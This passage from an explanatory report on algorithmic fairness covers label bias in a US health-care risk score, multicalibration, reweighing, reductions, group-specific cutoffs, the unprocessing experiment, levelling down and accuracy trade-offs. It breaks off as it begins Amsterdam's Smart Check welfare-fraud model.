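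In a hypothetical example, each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a white patient and $1,600 for a black patient. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives the same score, $8,000, to a white patient with four conditions and a black patient with five. Comparing its predictions with recorded cost would therefore reveal no error.

### What the 46.5% figure measures

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. For this calculation, they replaced a white patient above the 97th percentile with a black patient below it if the black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the black and white patients at the margin were equally healthy.

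Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the 46.5% as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. But the simulation used the conditions patients actually had in the year the score was meant to predict, not a new model, and a hospital could not have known those conditions in advance. The figure shows how far the selection was from treating equally sick patients alike, and a real model would probably achieve much less.

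Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three models that differed only in their target. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. None used race. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score, in data held out from training.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
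|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of selected patients who were black. But the selected patients accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to a health system that hopes to save money. Avoidable cost looks like a better target for saving money. It identified more of the spending that these programmes can prevent, and it still raised the black share by about half.

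Doctors did little to offset the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### The trial with the maker

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the software's maker only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores.

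The researchers and the company then trained the model to predict an index that combined health and cost. They kept the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

This is strong evidence that the choice of target caused most of the disparity, since little else changed. But the test used stored data, and the researchers only hoped that the company would include the improvement in a later version. The measure of success was also probably similar to part of the new target, so blood tests would have been a more independent check.

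### Choosing what to predict

Researchers call this problem label bias, because the recorded outcome, or label, differs systematically from the outcome that matters. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes outcomes that are impossible to observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that organisations could measure but have not, such as detailed health needs. This difference helps explain why the health-care score was easier to repair than COMPAS, since the hospital already had diagnoses and test results on file. Training on past human decisions, as Amsterdam did for its welfare-fraud model, can introduce label bias too.

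Better targets can still have some of the same flaws. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) warns that if access to care affects a recorded outcome, a model can predict that outcome accurately and still give a distorted picture of patients' health. This objection applies to a count of chronic conditions, because a condition appears in the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. If black patients' conditions go undiagnosed more often, the true disparity was larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

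Extra care can also change the outcome that a model learns from. A patient whom the programme keeps out of hospital will have low recorded costs, and a model might then learn that similar patients need little help. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) therefore defines the target for care management as the expected cost without enrolment. Only about 0.9% of the records in its data involved enrolled patients, so the distortion there is probably small. Even this work on choosing targets uses cost as a proxy for need, although the researchers acknowledge that the proxy is imperfect.

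Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, audited the score again using synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They converted each score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and sorted the patient-years into "pockets" of medically similar cases. On average, the score predicted 1.35 conditions and patients had 1.36. But the score predicted 0.78 too few in one pocket, which contained a third of the patient-years and consisted mostly of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions. It predicted too many in the four healthier pockets, so the errors nearly cancelled out.

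The score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for black patients than for white patients. This was partly because 49% of black patient-years were in the high-blood-pressure group, compared with 33% of white patient-years. But even within that group the gap was 0.61, so the score also treated medically similar patients differently.

Modenesi and colleagues then trained one model to predict cost and another to predict the number of health conditions. The racial gap shrank to 0.13 in the conditions model. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a gap that the conditions model did not show and that an audit of race alone would have missed. The records are synthetic, so the exact figures may not hold for the original patients.

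### Calibration in many groups at once

A risk score can be calibrated for a large group overall but too high for some of its subgroups and too low for others, because the errors cancel out in the average. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed multicalibration, which requires a score to be calibrated in each of a large collection of groups.

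The groups can overlap, and they need not involve a protected characteristic. They might include every group defined by up to four facts about a patient, such as older women with diabetes who live in poor areas. Covering every possible group would require a perfect prediction for each person, so the collection includes only reasonably large groups that a simple rule can pick out from the data.

The definition uses a tolerance, α. A score is α-multicalibrated if this holds for every group S in the collection and every score v:

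|average true risk of people in S with score v − v| ≤ α

With a tolerance of 0.01, people with a score of 20% must have an average risk between 19% and 21% in every group. The definition allows exceptions for up to a share α of each group.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave a procedure for producing such a score:

1. Start with the scores of an existing model, or give everyone 50%.
2. Take a group and find its members with roughly the same score. Skip them if there are too few.
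3. Compare their average score with how often people like them have the outcome.
4. If the difference exceeds the tolerance, shift all their scores by that difference.
5. Go through every group and score in this way, and repeat until a full pass changes nothing. Then give people with nearly the same score their average score.

Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of a heart attack for each of 1,000 patients, and 200 of them have one, so the model is calibrated overall. The collection contains three groups: everyone, patients aged 65 or over, and patients born abroad. The tolerance is 2 percentage points.

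| Patients | Number | Actual rate | Starting score | After pass 1 | After pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over, born abroad | 200 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 65 or over, born locally | 300 | 20% | 20% | 28% | 20% |
| Under 65, born abroad | 200 | 15% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Under 65, born locally | 300 | 10% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

In the first pass, the procedure checks all patients together and finds no error. Among the 500 older patients, 140 (28%) have a heart attack, so it raises their scores to 28%. It then checks patients born abroad, who now have two different scores. Those with a score of 28% have an actual rate of 40%, and those with a score of 20% have an actual rate of 15%, so it corrects both scores.

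In the second pass, the check on all patients finds that those with a score of 20% have an actual rate of 10%, and those with a score of 28% have an actual rate of 20%. After both scores are corrected, a third pass changes nothing. The first correction had made the scores of older locally born patients less accurate, but a later check fixed them. The procedure also identified the high-risk patients who were both older and born abroad, although that combination was not in the collection of groups.

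The process has to end because each correction brings the scores closer to the true risks overall. If n people have an average error of δ, shifting their scores by δ reduces the sum of their squared errors by:

2δ × nδ − nδ² = nδ²

In the example, the sum starts at 11.5, and the five corrections reduce it by 3.2, 2.88, 0.5, 3 and 1.92. The sum cannot fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited.

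For the same reason, multicalibration need not make a model much less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that it raises the average squared error by less than 6α compared with the original model, where α is the tolerance. On its own this guarantee is loose, because a tolerance of 0.01 allows an increase of nearly 0.06, about five times the starting error in the example. But they also proved that if the procedure changes a model's predictions a lot, it improves them.

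With real data, the procedure may correct random noise, because it repeatedly uses the same records and each correction affects which patients it checks next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by hiding the exact rates. The procedure receives only confirmation that a score is close enough or, if it isn't, an approximate rate. Minimum group sizes also help. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* used a tolerance of 0.01 and ignored groups below 0.1% of the sample.

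Multicalibration does not equalize error rates, and the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still applies to it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept this. In their example, a genetics company estimates customers' risk of Tay-Sachs, a disease much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. They would not want the company to lower its estimates for Ashkenazi customers to even out the errors, but they do want it to look for differences in risk among those customers instead of relying on ancestry alone.

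### Clinical use at Clalit

In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) tested an adapted version of the procedure on patients of Clalit, a large Israeli health organisation. They used two widely known models, the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate the risk of heart attack and stroke, and FRAX, which estimates the risk of bone fractures. The data covered 1,021,041 patients for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 1,116,324 for FRAX.

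They defined subgroups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. According to *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, each subgroup had at least 5,000 people, and the researchers tested the corrected scores on the 30% of patients whose data the procedure had not used.

Before the correction, both models were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many subgroups. Barda and colleagues measured this with calibration in the large, which compares a group's average predicted risk with its actual rate and equals 1 when the two match. The correction reduced the variance of this measure across subgroups by 98.8% for the heart model and 94.3% for the fracture model. Because variance uses squared distances, the typical spread between subgroups fell less, by about 89% and 76%.

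In early results from the project, the corrected heart model had a value of 0.97 at the 20th percentile of subgroups and 1.07 at the 80th. The corrected fracture model had values of 0.95 and 1.03. Neither model became worse at ranking patients by risk.

These are large improvements, but Barda and colleagues tested the corrected models only on other Clalit patients. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) studied distribution shift, where the patients a model scores differ from those it was trained on. They used multiaccuracy, a weaker condition that requires only the average score in each group to be right. In two experiments, which simulated changes in place and time and the effects of migration, the correction still reduced the average subgroup error by 71.8%.

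Other health-care scores have similar problems. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* reports that older British tools for predicting heart disease were unevenly calibrated across white European, South Asian and black British patients. The developers of the newer QRISK3 and QR4 models added information such as ethnicity and deprivation, and checked calibration in subgroups.

A single correction for all patients may not be enough. Modenesi and colleagues audited APACHE IVa, a score that hospitals use to estimate the risk of death in intensive care. It predicted that 11.0% of patients would die, but only 8.1% did. In an exploratory analysis, the score predicted more than twice the actual death rate in one low-risk group (5.4% predicted, 2.4% actual) but was nearly right in a moderate-risk group (5.7% predicted, 5.4% actual). If a hospital scaled every prediction down to match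 the overall death rate, the prediction for the moderate-risk group would fall to about 4.2%, below the actual 5.4%.

### More groups, the same target

Multicalibration would have done little for the black patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study. Black patients cost about 3% more than white patients at the median score and 4% more in the top 5% of scores, so correcting the cost predictions by race would have raised their scores only slightly. But at the 97th percentile, black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

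In other cases, multicalibration could make the disparity worse. In the earlier example, each condition costs $2,000 for white patients and $1,600 for black patients. If a fifth of the patients are black, a model that uses only the number of conditions predicts a cost of $7,680 for everyone with four conditions. It treats equally sick patients alike, but it overestimates the cost of black patients by $1,280 and underestimates that of white patients by $320. Multicalibration by race would remove both errors by changing the scores to $6,400 for black patients and $8,000 for white patients. A hospital that ranks patients by score would then put white patients ahead of equally sick black patients.

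Adding more groups would not solve this. If the collection also included black patients with diabetes or kidney disease, the procedure would match the lower spending on each group more closely. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration does not address "unfair" data. They designed it to prevent a model from adding its own errors to those already in the records.

The procedure fits scores to whatever rates its users supply. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* used it to match an existing model to published death rates by age and sex, because the researchers had no individual records of COVID-19 patients. They had also planned to use death rates for people with particular illnesses, but left them out because they doubted the quality of the published figures. For a cost-based score, the equivalent precaution would be to check whether spending reflects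 need before correcting the score.

*Against reflexive recalibration* criticises researchers who adjust a clinical model without asking why its predictions are wrong. One of its examples is the Framingham heart-disease model, which overestimated risk for groups including Japanese American and Hispanic men. Researchers recalibrated the model but did not discuss the cause. The cause matters because a group can have a low recorded rate of disease if its members are healthier or if doctors diagnose them less often. Lowering the group's scores makes sense only if its members are healthier.

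The two remedies work best together, with the choice of target coming first. The health-based model that Modenesi and colleagues trained still underestimated black patients' conditions by 0.13 more than white patients', and multicalibration could reduce a gap like that. Someone still has to question the target, and Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that every audit should do so. They want auditors to document who chose the objective, what alternatives those people considered, and why they think the recorded outcome represents the real goal.

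## Comparing methods that correct a model: an experiment on thousands of models

Even a lender or hospital that predicts the right outcome may have a model that treats groups differently. The organization can correct the data, the training or the model's outputs, and researchers have proposed many ways of doing each. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained and tested 11,000 models to compare several well-known methods. None clearly did better than setting a separate cutoff for each group, one of the simplest corrections.

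### Changing the data: reweighing

Reweighing keeps every training record as it is but makes some records count for more. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each record a weight that depends only on the person's group and recorded outcome, or label:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. A combination that is rarer than expected gets a weight above 1.

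In their example, an employer accepted two of the five women who applied for a job and four of the five men. Women made up 50% of applicants, and the employer accepted 60% of applicants overall. If acceptance were independent of sex, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of all applicants. They actually make up 20%, so each accepted woman gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.2, or 1.5.

| | Number | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
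|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

After weighting, the acceptance rate is three in five for both sexes. The employer then trains an ordinary model on the weighted records, so a mistake about the rejected man counts twice as much as one about a record with a weight of 1. If the training software doesn't accept weights, the employer can copy or drop records in proportion to their weights.

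Kamiran and Calders tried several versions on US census records of 48,842 people, to predict who had a high income. An ordinary decision tree predicted a high income for men more often than for women, by 16.5 percentage points. With sex deleted from the data, the gap was 16.7 points. Copying and dropping records, starting with the borderline ones, cut the gap to 3.3 points, and accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%.

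The weights equalize the labels in the training data, but this does not guarantee equal decisions. Suppose after reweighing, every man gets a score of 0.6, while half the women get 0.9 and the other half 0.3. The average score is 0.6 for both sexes, but a cutoff of 0.5 accepts all the men and only half the women. Amsterdam, which used reweighing on its welfare-fraud model, had to check the model's decisions as well as the data.

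### Changing the training: reductions

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, adjust the training according to what the model does. Their method turns one hard task, training under a fairness condition, into a series of ordinary training runs. For demographic parity it works like this:

1. Train a model in the usual way, with every mistake costing 1.
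2. Compare each group's selection rate with the overall rate.
3. Make it more expensive to select people from a group with too high a rate, and cheaper to select people from a group with too low a rate.
4. Retrain the model with the new costs.
5. Repeat until changing the costs or the model would bring almost no further gain.

Suppose a lender has two groups of equal size and the procedure has reached a penalty of 0.2, which adds 0.2 to the loss for approving someone in group A and subtracts 0.2 for approving someone in group B. If an applicant in group A will repay with probability p, refusing them has an expected loss of p, because refusal is a mistake if they would have repaid. Approving them has an expected loss of (1 − p) + 0.2, which is lower when p is above 0.6. The same calculation gives a cutoff of 0.4 for group B, and without a penalty the cutoff would be 0.5 for everyone. So if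 the model's inputs reveal the group, the penalty has the same effect as a separate cutoff for each group.

The software carries out each round as weighted training, where a record's weight is the difference in loss between the two decisions. With a penalty of 0.2, people in group A who repaid have a weight of 0.8, and those who missed payments have a weight of 1.2. In group B the weights are swapped. This resembles reweighing, except that the weights keep changing in response to the model's decisions. A penalty above 1 can also reverse a label. With a penalty of 1.5, someone in group A who repaid becomes an example of a person to refuse, with a weight of 0.5.

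A running total θ for each constraint controls the penalties. Every round adds a multiple of the amount by which the latest model exceeded the permitted gap, or subtracts if the model stayed within it. The penalty for constraint k is then:

λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θⱼ))

The sum is over all the constraints, and B is the maximum total penalty. Because of the exponential, a constraint that the models keep violating soon accounts for most of the total. Agarwal and colleagues describe the procedure as a game in which one player picks models to keep the loss low and the other picks penalties to increase it when constraints are violated.

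The result is a collection of models, one from each round, and the lender picks one at random for each decision. Mixing models can meet a target that no single model meets. If one model approves 46% of group B and another 54%, using each half the time gives 50%. A lender that wants a single fixed model can try a range of penalties and keep the model with the best results. Users of this version should check what the tolerance means, because *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of practical summaries of such methods, notes that the gap between two groups can be twice the number they enter.

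The method can enforce equalized odds by setting separate penalties for people who repaid and people who didn't. It can't enforce predictive parity or calibration, since those criteria compare people who received the same prediction, and retraining changes who those people are. Its guarantee is also weaker for small groups because, for most kinds of model, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the group's size. A group of 100 has about ten times the margin of a group of 10,000.

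Agarwal and colleagues found that reductions generally matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and separate cutoffs on four datasets, including ProPublica's COMPAS records. Reweighing often left a substantial disparity. Separate cutoffs removed the disparity but sometimes led to more errors than reductions did. The original reductions method handles only yes-or-no outcomes, and *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to tasks with more than two possible outcomes.

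### Changing the outputs: a cutoff for each group

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) change only how the organisation uses a model's scores, not the model itself. They start from the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis). If a lender sets the cutoff so high that nobody qualifies, both rates are zero, at the bottom left of the graph. As the lender lowers the cutoff, the curve rises towards the top right, where everyone qualifies. A steep initial rise means the score separates good borrowers from bad ones well.

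Each group has its own curve, and each point on a curve corresponds to a cutoff. To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender picks a point at the same height on each curve. Many heights meet this requirement, so the lender picks the one with the lowest total cost of mistakes.

Equalized odds is harder to meet, because both rates have to match and the curves may never cross except at the corners. Random decisions get around this. Suppose one cutoff for group A gives a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. The score is less informative for group B, where one cutoff gives 50% and 10%, and the next gives 80% and 30%. Using each of group B's cutoffs half the time gives 65% and 20%. The lender now has to bring group A down to the same point. It could apply the usual cutoff to three quarters of group A and, for the rest, ignore the score and approve one in five by lottery:

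True positive rate = 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%

False positive rate = 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 20% = 20%

The criterion now holds only because the lender has discarded information about group A. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that equalized odds forces a lender to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict.

They estimated the cost using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Their hypothetical lender makes money on people with less than an 18% chance of falling at least 90 days behind on an account. The table compares the lender's profit under different rules with the most it could earn if it could freely choose a cutoff for each racial group.

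| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

These figures are better for comparing the rules than for predicting a real lender's losses, because people miss payments on an account far more often than they default on a particular new loan. Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in making the lender bear the cost. Under a single cutoff, a lender loses little by predicting badly for a small group, while equal opportunity gives it a reason to collect better information about that group. They also recommend investing in better data before adjusting cutoffs.

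### The law and separate cutoffs

A serious practical drawback of separate cutoffs is that the organisation has to know each person's group when it decides and treat people differently because of it. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction, so a lender that openly used different cutoffs for black and white applicants would struggle to defend it. Kamiran and Calders also cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that stopped insurers from charging women less than men, despite clear evidence that male drivers had more accidents.

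This is why Kamiran and Calders rejected separate cutoffs for their own purposes. They also thought it contradictory to use sex in a decision meant to be independent of sex. Reweighing and reductions need group membership only during training.

This may make less difference in practice than it seems, because a model can often infer a person's group from other information. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) cites work by Lohaus and colleagues on methods that enforce demographic parity. Their decisions about individuals were statistically indistinguishable from those made by explicitly adjusting by group. If so, the law may permit one method and forbid another even though both approve mostly the same people.

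### The unprocessing experiment

Agarwal and colleagues had found that separate cutoffs sometimes did worse than reductions, and many later papers also claimed to improve on cutoffs. Cruz and Hardt suspected that these comparisons were unfair in two ways.

Methods were hard to compare because they left gaps of different sizes between groups' error rates. Researchers usually set cutoffs to make the error rates exactly equal, while other methods left a small gap and gained some accuracy from it. Cruz and Hardt wrote software that finds the most accurate cutoffs for any permitted gap, so that they could compare methods at the same level of disparity. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of 5 percentage points also removed the need for random decisions.

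The methods also started from different models, so a new method might look better only because its underlying scores were more accurate. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt took each finished model and chose the group cutoffs that made it most accurate, regardless of fairness. They call this unprocessing because it roughly undoes a fairness correction.

Suppose model A is uncorrected, with 83% accuracy and a 30-point gap in error rates, and model B is corrected, with 81% accuracy and a 10-point gap. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy to only 82%, A has the better underlying scores. A should therefore reach at least 81% accuracy after new cutoffs reduce its gap to 10 points, and this can be tested.

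Most of the data came from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. Cruz and Hardt used it for five prediction tasks: people's income, employment, commuting time, health insurance coverage and whether they had moved house. The datasets had between 0.6 million and 2.3 million records. They measured unfairness as the largest difference in true or false positive rates between any two of four racial groups.

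They tested four standard kinds of model, alone and in combination with five fairness methods. Two of these methods change the data and three change the training, including both versions of reductions. They trained each of the 20 combinations 50 times with different settings, producing 1,000 models per dataset. Further tests with only two racial groups and with a medical survey brought the total to 11,000.

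For each dataset, the researchers picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its cutoffs to allow larger or smaller disparities. On held-out test data, this model matched or beat all the others at every level of disparity, within the margin of statistical error. Methods that changed the data generally performed poorly. Reductions did better, but the version that mixes models took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

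Hardt and colleagues had already given a theoretical reason to expect this. If a model's scores are close to the true probability of the outcome given everything known about a person, adjusting its cutoffs gives nearly the best result any method could achieve under equalized odds. Modern models probably get close enough on tables of census data.

On three of the five survey datasets, however, the most accurate model after unprocessing was built with a fairness method. The method changed the data in two cases and the training in the third. Cruz and Hardt suggest that the extra computing time may have helped these methods produce better scores.

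This is strong evidence about equalized odds on large tables of data, and it set the standard for later comparisons. But Cruz and Hardt did not test reweighing, demographic parity, images or text. A lender that is not allowed to use race when making decisions also cannot use the method that performed best.

Some later researchers have questioned comparisons that use a single fairness measure. In 2026 Elzayn and Goldin found, in their COMPAS experiments, that methods which reduced one kind of disparity tended to increase another. A comparison based only on equalized odds would miss this. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs in Machine Learning Systems*, similarly criticise medical imaging researchers for typically testing one kind of fairness at a time. Neither criticism overturns the finding on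 cutoffs, but both suggest that an organisation should check other measures before adopting cutoffs.

### Levelling down

A gap between two groups can close because the worse-off group does better or because the better-off group does worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues call the second case levelling down when the loss to one group does not benefit the other. The earlier lottery for group A is a clear example.

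Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among black patients than among white ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 will develop cancer. The hospital first lowers the cutoff for black patients until it thinks more false alarms would be unacceptable. It can then close the remaining gap by raising the cutoff for white patients, or by accepting more false alarms and lowering the cutoff for black patients further.

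| | Original system | Lower cutoff for black patients | Gap closed by levelling down | Gap closed by levelling up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, black patients | 70% | 78% | 78% | 85% |
| True positive rate, white patients | 85% | 85% | 78% | 85% |
| Gap | 15 points | 7 points | 0 | 0 |
| Missed cancers | 450 | 370 | 440 | 300 |
| False alarms | 1,800 | 2,250 | 1,980 | 2,880 |

Levelling down gives a perfect score on equal opportunity, but it misses 70 more cancers than the system with a 7-point gap and finds no more cancers among black patients. If a report gave only the gap, levelling down would rank above the better system.

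This happens easily because a fairness criterion requires two rates to be equal but doesn't set how high they should be. A method designed to keep accuracy high as well will change the least certain predictions, since those changes reduce accuracy the least. Some of these predictions are usually in the better-off group. Raising the worse-off group's rate to match the better-off group's would mean changing more certain predictions.

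Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples from two popular software packages, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the correction raised the rate for one sex and lowered it for the other. They admit that this doesn't prove levelling down, because the results don't show whether the loss was necessary for the gain. They also cite more worrying evidence from image recognition, where Zietlow and colleagues found that most fairness methods reduced the average true positive rate for every group.

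The loss can be justified if it brings some other benefit. If the hospital could do only a fixed number of follow-up scans, raising the cutoff for white patients would free 340 of them. At the rates in the table, using those scans for black patients would find about 34 more cancers. That is fewer than the 70 the hospital would miss by raising the cutoff, but it would at least face a real choice between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues also allow for levelling down as a protest. They describe how Benton County in Oregon suspended all marriage licences while the courts considered same-sex marriage, partly to press the state to extend the right.

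American law has sometimes allowed much less sympathetic cases. When courts ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, which left white residents worse off without benefiting black residents. The Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal rates. A hospital might require a true positive rate of at least 85% in every group and place no limit on how well any group may do. It would then have no reason to make the system worse for white patients. The reductions approach could enforce such a rule, because it accepts any condition that sets a lower or upper limit on a group's true positive rate. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and a high one can cause many false alarms. In the example, raising the true positive rate for black patients from 78% to 85% finds 70 more cancers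 and causes 630 more false alarms. Better data about black patients would be preferable if the hospital could get it, since it might reduce both missed cancers and false alarms.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Kamiran and Calders proved that reducing a gap in selection rates must cost accuracy if the model already predicts every recorded label correctly. If the number of people selected stays the same, the smallest possible loss is:

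loss of accuracy = 2 × (share of people in one group) × (share in the other) × (reduction in the gap)

For the ten job applicants, removing the 40-point gap lowers accuracy by 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20 points. Two of the ten decisions change, with one more woman accepted and one more man rejected.

The loss is smaller with an imperfect model because some changes correct wrong predictions. If the changes are random within each group, the loss above is multiplied by (2 × accuracy − 1). For the census decision tree, random changes that narrowed the gap by 13.2 points would lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. The method actually used concentrated on borderline cases and lowered accuracy by 1.75 points.

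Other researchers found hardly any loss of accuracy. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) tested models that allocate scarce resources in several areas of public policy and found the trade-off negligible in practice. Agarwal and colleagues reported that most methods greatly reduced disparities with little effect on accuracy, although accuracy fell more on Dutch census data. In Cruz and Hardt's experiment, some models with a fairness method were more accurate than models of the same type without one.

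These results are compatible with the proof, which shows that there is some loss but not that it is large enough to notice. Many programmes can help only a small share of the people who need it, and many people near the cutoff may have almost the same score. Suppose a city with 500 places gives 40 of them to people who each have a 52% chance of needing help, instead of to people who each have a 55% chance. On average, it would reach 1.2 fewer people in need.

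How much performance a model loses also depends on the fairness criterion. A perfect model satisfies equal opportunity but usually not demographic parity, so demographic parity should reduce performance more. In the credit-score study, it caused the largest loss of any rule. For the combined disparities in Elzayn and Goldin's accounting identity, greater accuracy means less unfairness.

Accuracy may be a poor standard when the labels are biased, as they would be if the employer in the first example had rejected qualified women. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge this but still measure accuracy against the recorded labels because they don't want to guess which labels are wrong.

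So making a model fairer seems to reduce its accuracy in some cases but not in others. An organisation can find out whether it does in its own case by training many models, since models with similar accuracy can have quite different disparities. The search for less discriminatory alternatives in lending relies on this variation.

### Comparing several measures at once

Training many models produces many combinations of accuracy and fairness, and a single score would hide the differences between them. Multi-objective methods treat each measure as a separate goal. They discard a model only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The models that remain form the Pareto front.

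In this invented example, a university has four models for admissions.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 20 points | 12 points |
| 2 | 84% | 12 points | 5 points |
| 3 | 83% | 13 points | 6 points |
| 4 | 82% | 3 points | 9 points |

Model 2 beats model 3 on every measure, so model 3 is ruled out. The other three are on the front, and the choice between them depends on priorities. Moving from model 1 to model 2 lowers accuracy by one point and more than halves the gap in true positive rates, which seems worthwhile. Model 4 makes sense only for someone who cares a lot about selection rates.

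Özbulak and colleagues use the same idea to compare whole systems. Judging an adjustable system by one setting can be misleading, because its settings offer a range of trade-offs. They measure how close these trade-offs come to the best possible results, how widely they are spread and how many there are, then show these qualities side by side on a radar chart. They tried this on three medical imaging datasets with several fairness measures at once.

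Adding measures usually leaves more models to choose from, which is a drawback. If the university ignored selection rates, model 2 would beat model 4 as well. With enough measures, almost every model might be best at something, so people have to decide which measures matter.

Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes*, include this decision in their method. Their software first tries many ordinary model settings and records the results on several fairness measures. Before choosing a model, people who know the application look at where the measures conflict, consider what harm could follow and give each measure a weight. The results were competitive with those of specialised fairness methods, including the reductions approach.

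One harm they consider is that a university might equalize admission rates by accepting underqualified applicants from a disadvantaged group, and those students' later failures could count against the whole group.

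## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: a bias that was corrected and then reversed

In 2023 Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The city had checked the model for bias and corrected the largest disparity it found. During the live test a disparity appeared in the opposite direction, and the city abandoned the project.

Officials had good reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were falsely accused. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

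### How Smart Check worked

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send the suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. These investigations can delay payments that people badly need, and more than half find no wrongdoing. In 2019, city staff began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. They wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share finding errors. They expected the model to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

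Employees would decide what happened after the model flagged an application. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official description of the system, one employee would check whether the application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, the number of addresses on file and whether they had received benefits before. It did not use sex, nationality, age or postcode. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each fact and adds up the results. Staff could see from the curves how much each fact raised or lowered a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

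Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the fullest account of how the model performed. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, could not get individual records because of data-protection law, so it wrote tests for city staff to run on them. The city returned confusion matrices for the model before and after its correction, covering three datasets and eight ways of grouping applicants. Lighthouse had to trust these totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, so small differences in the figures mean little.

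### Choosing what to equalise

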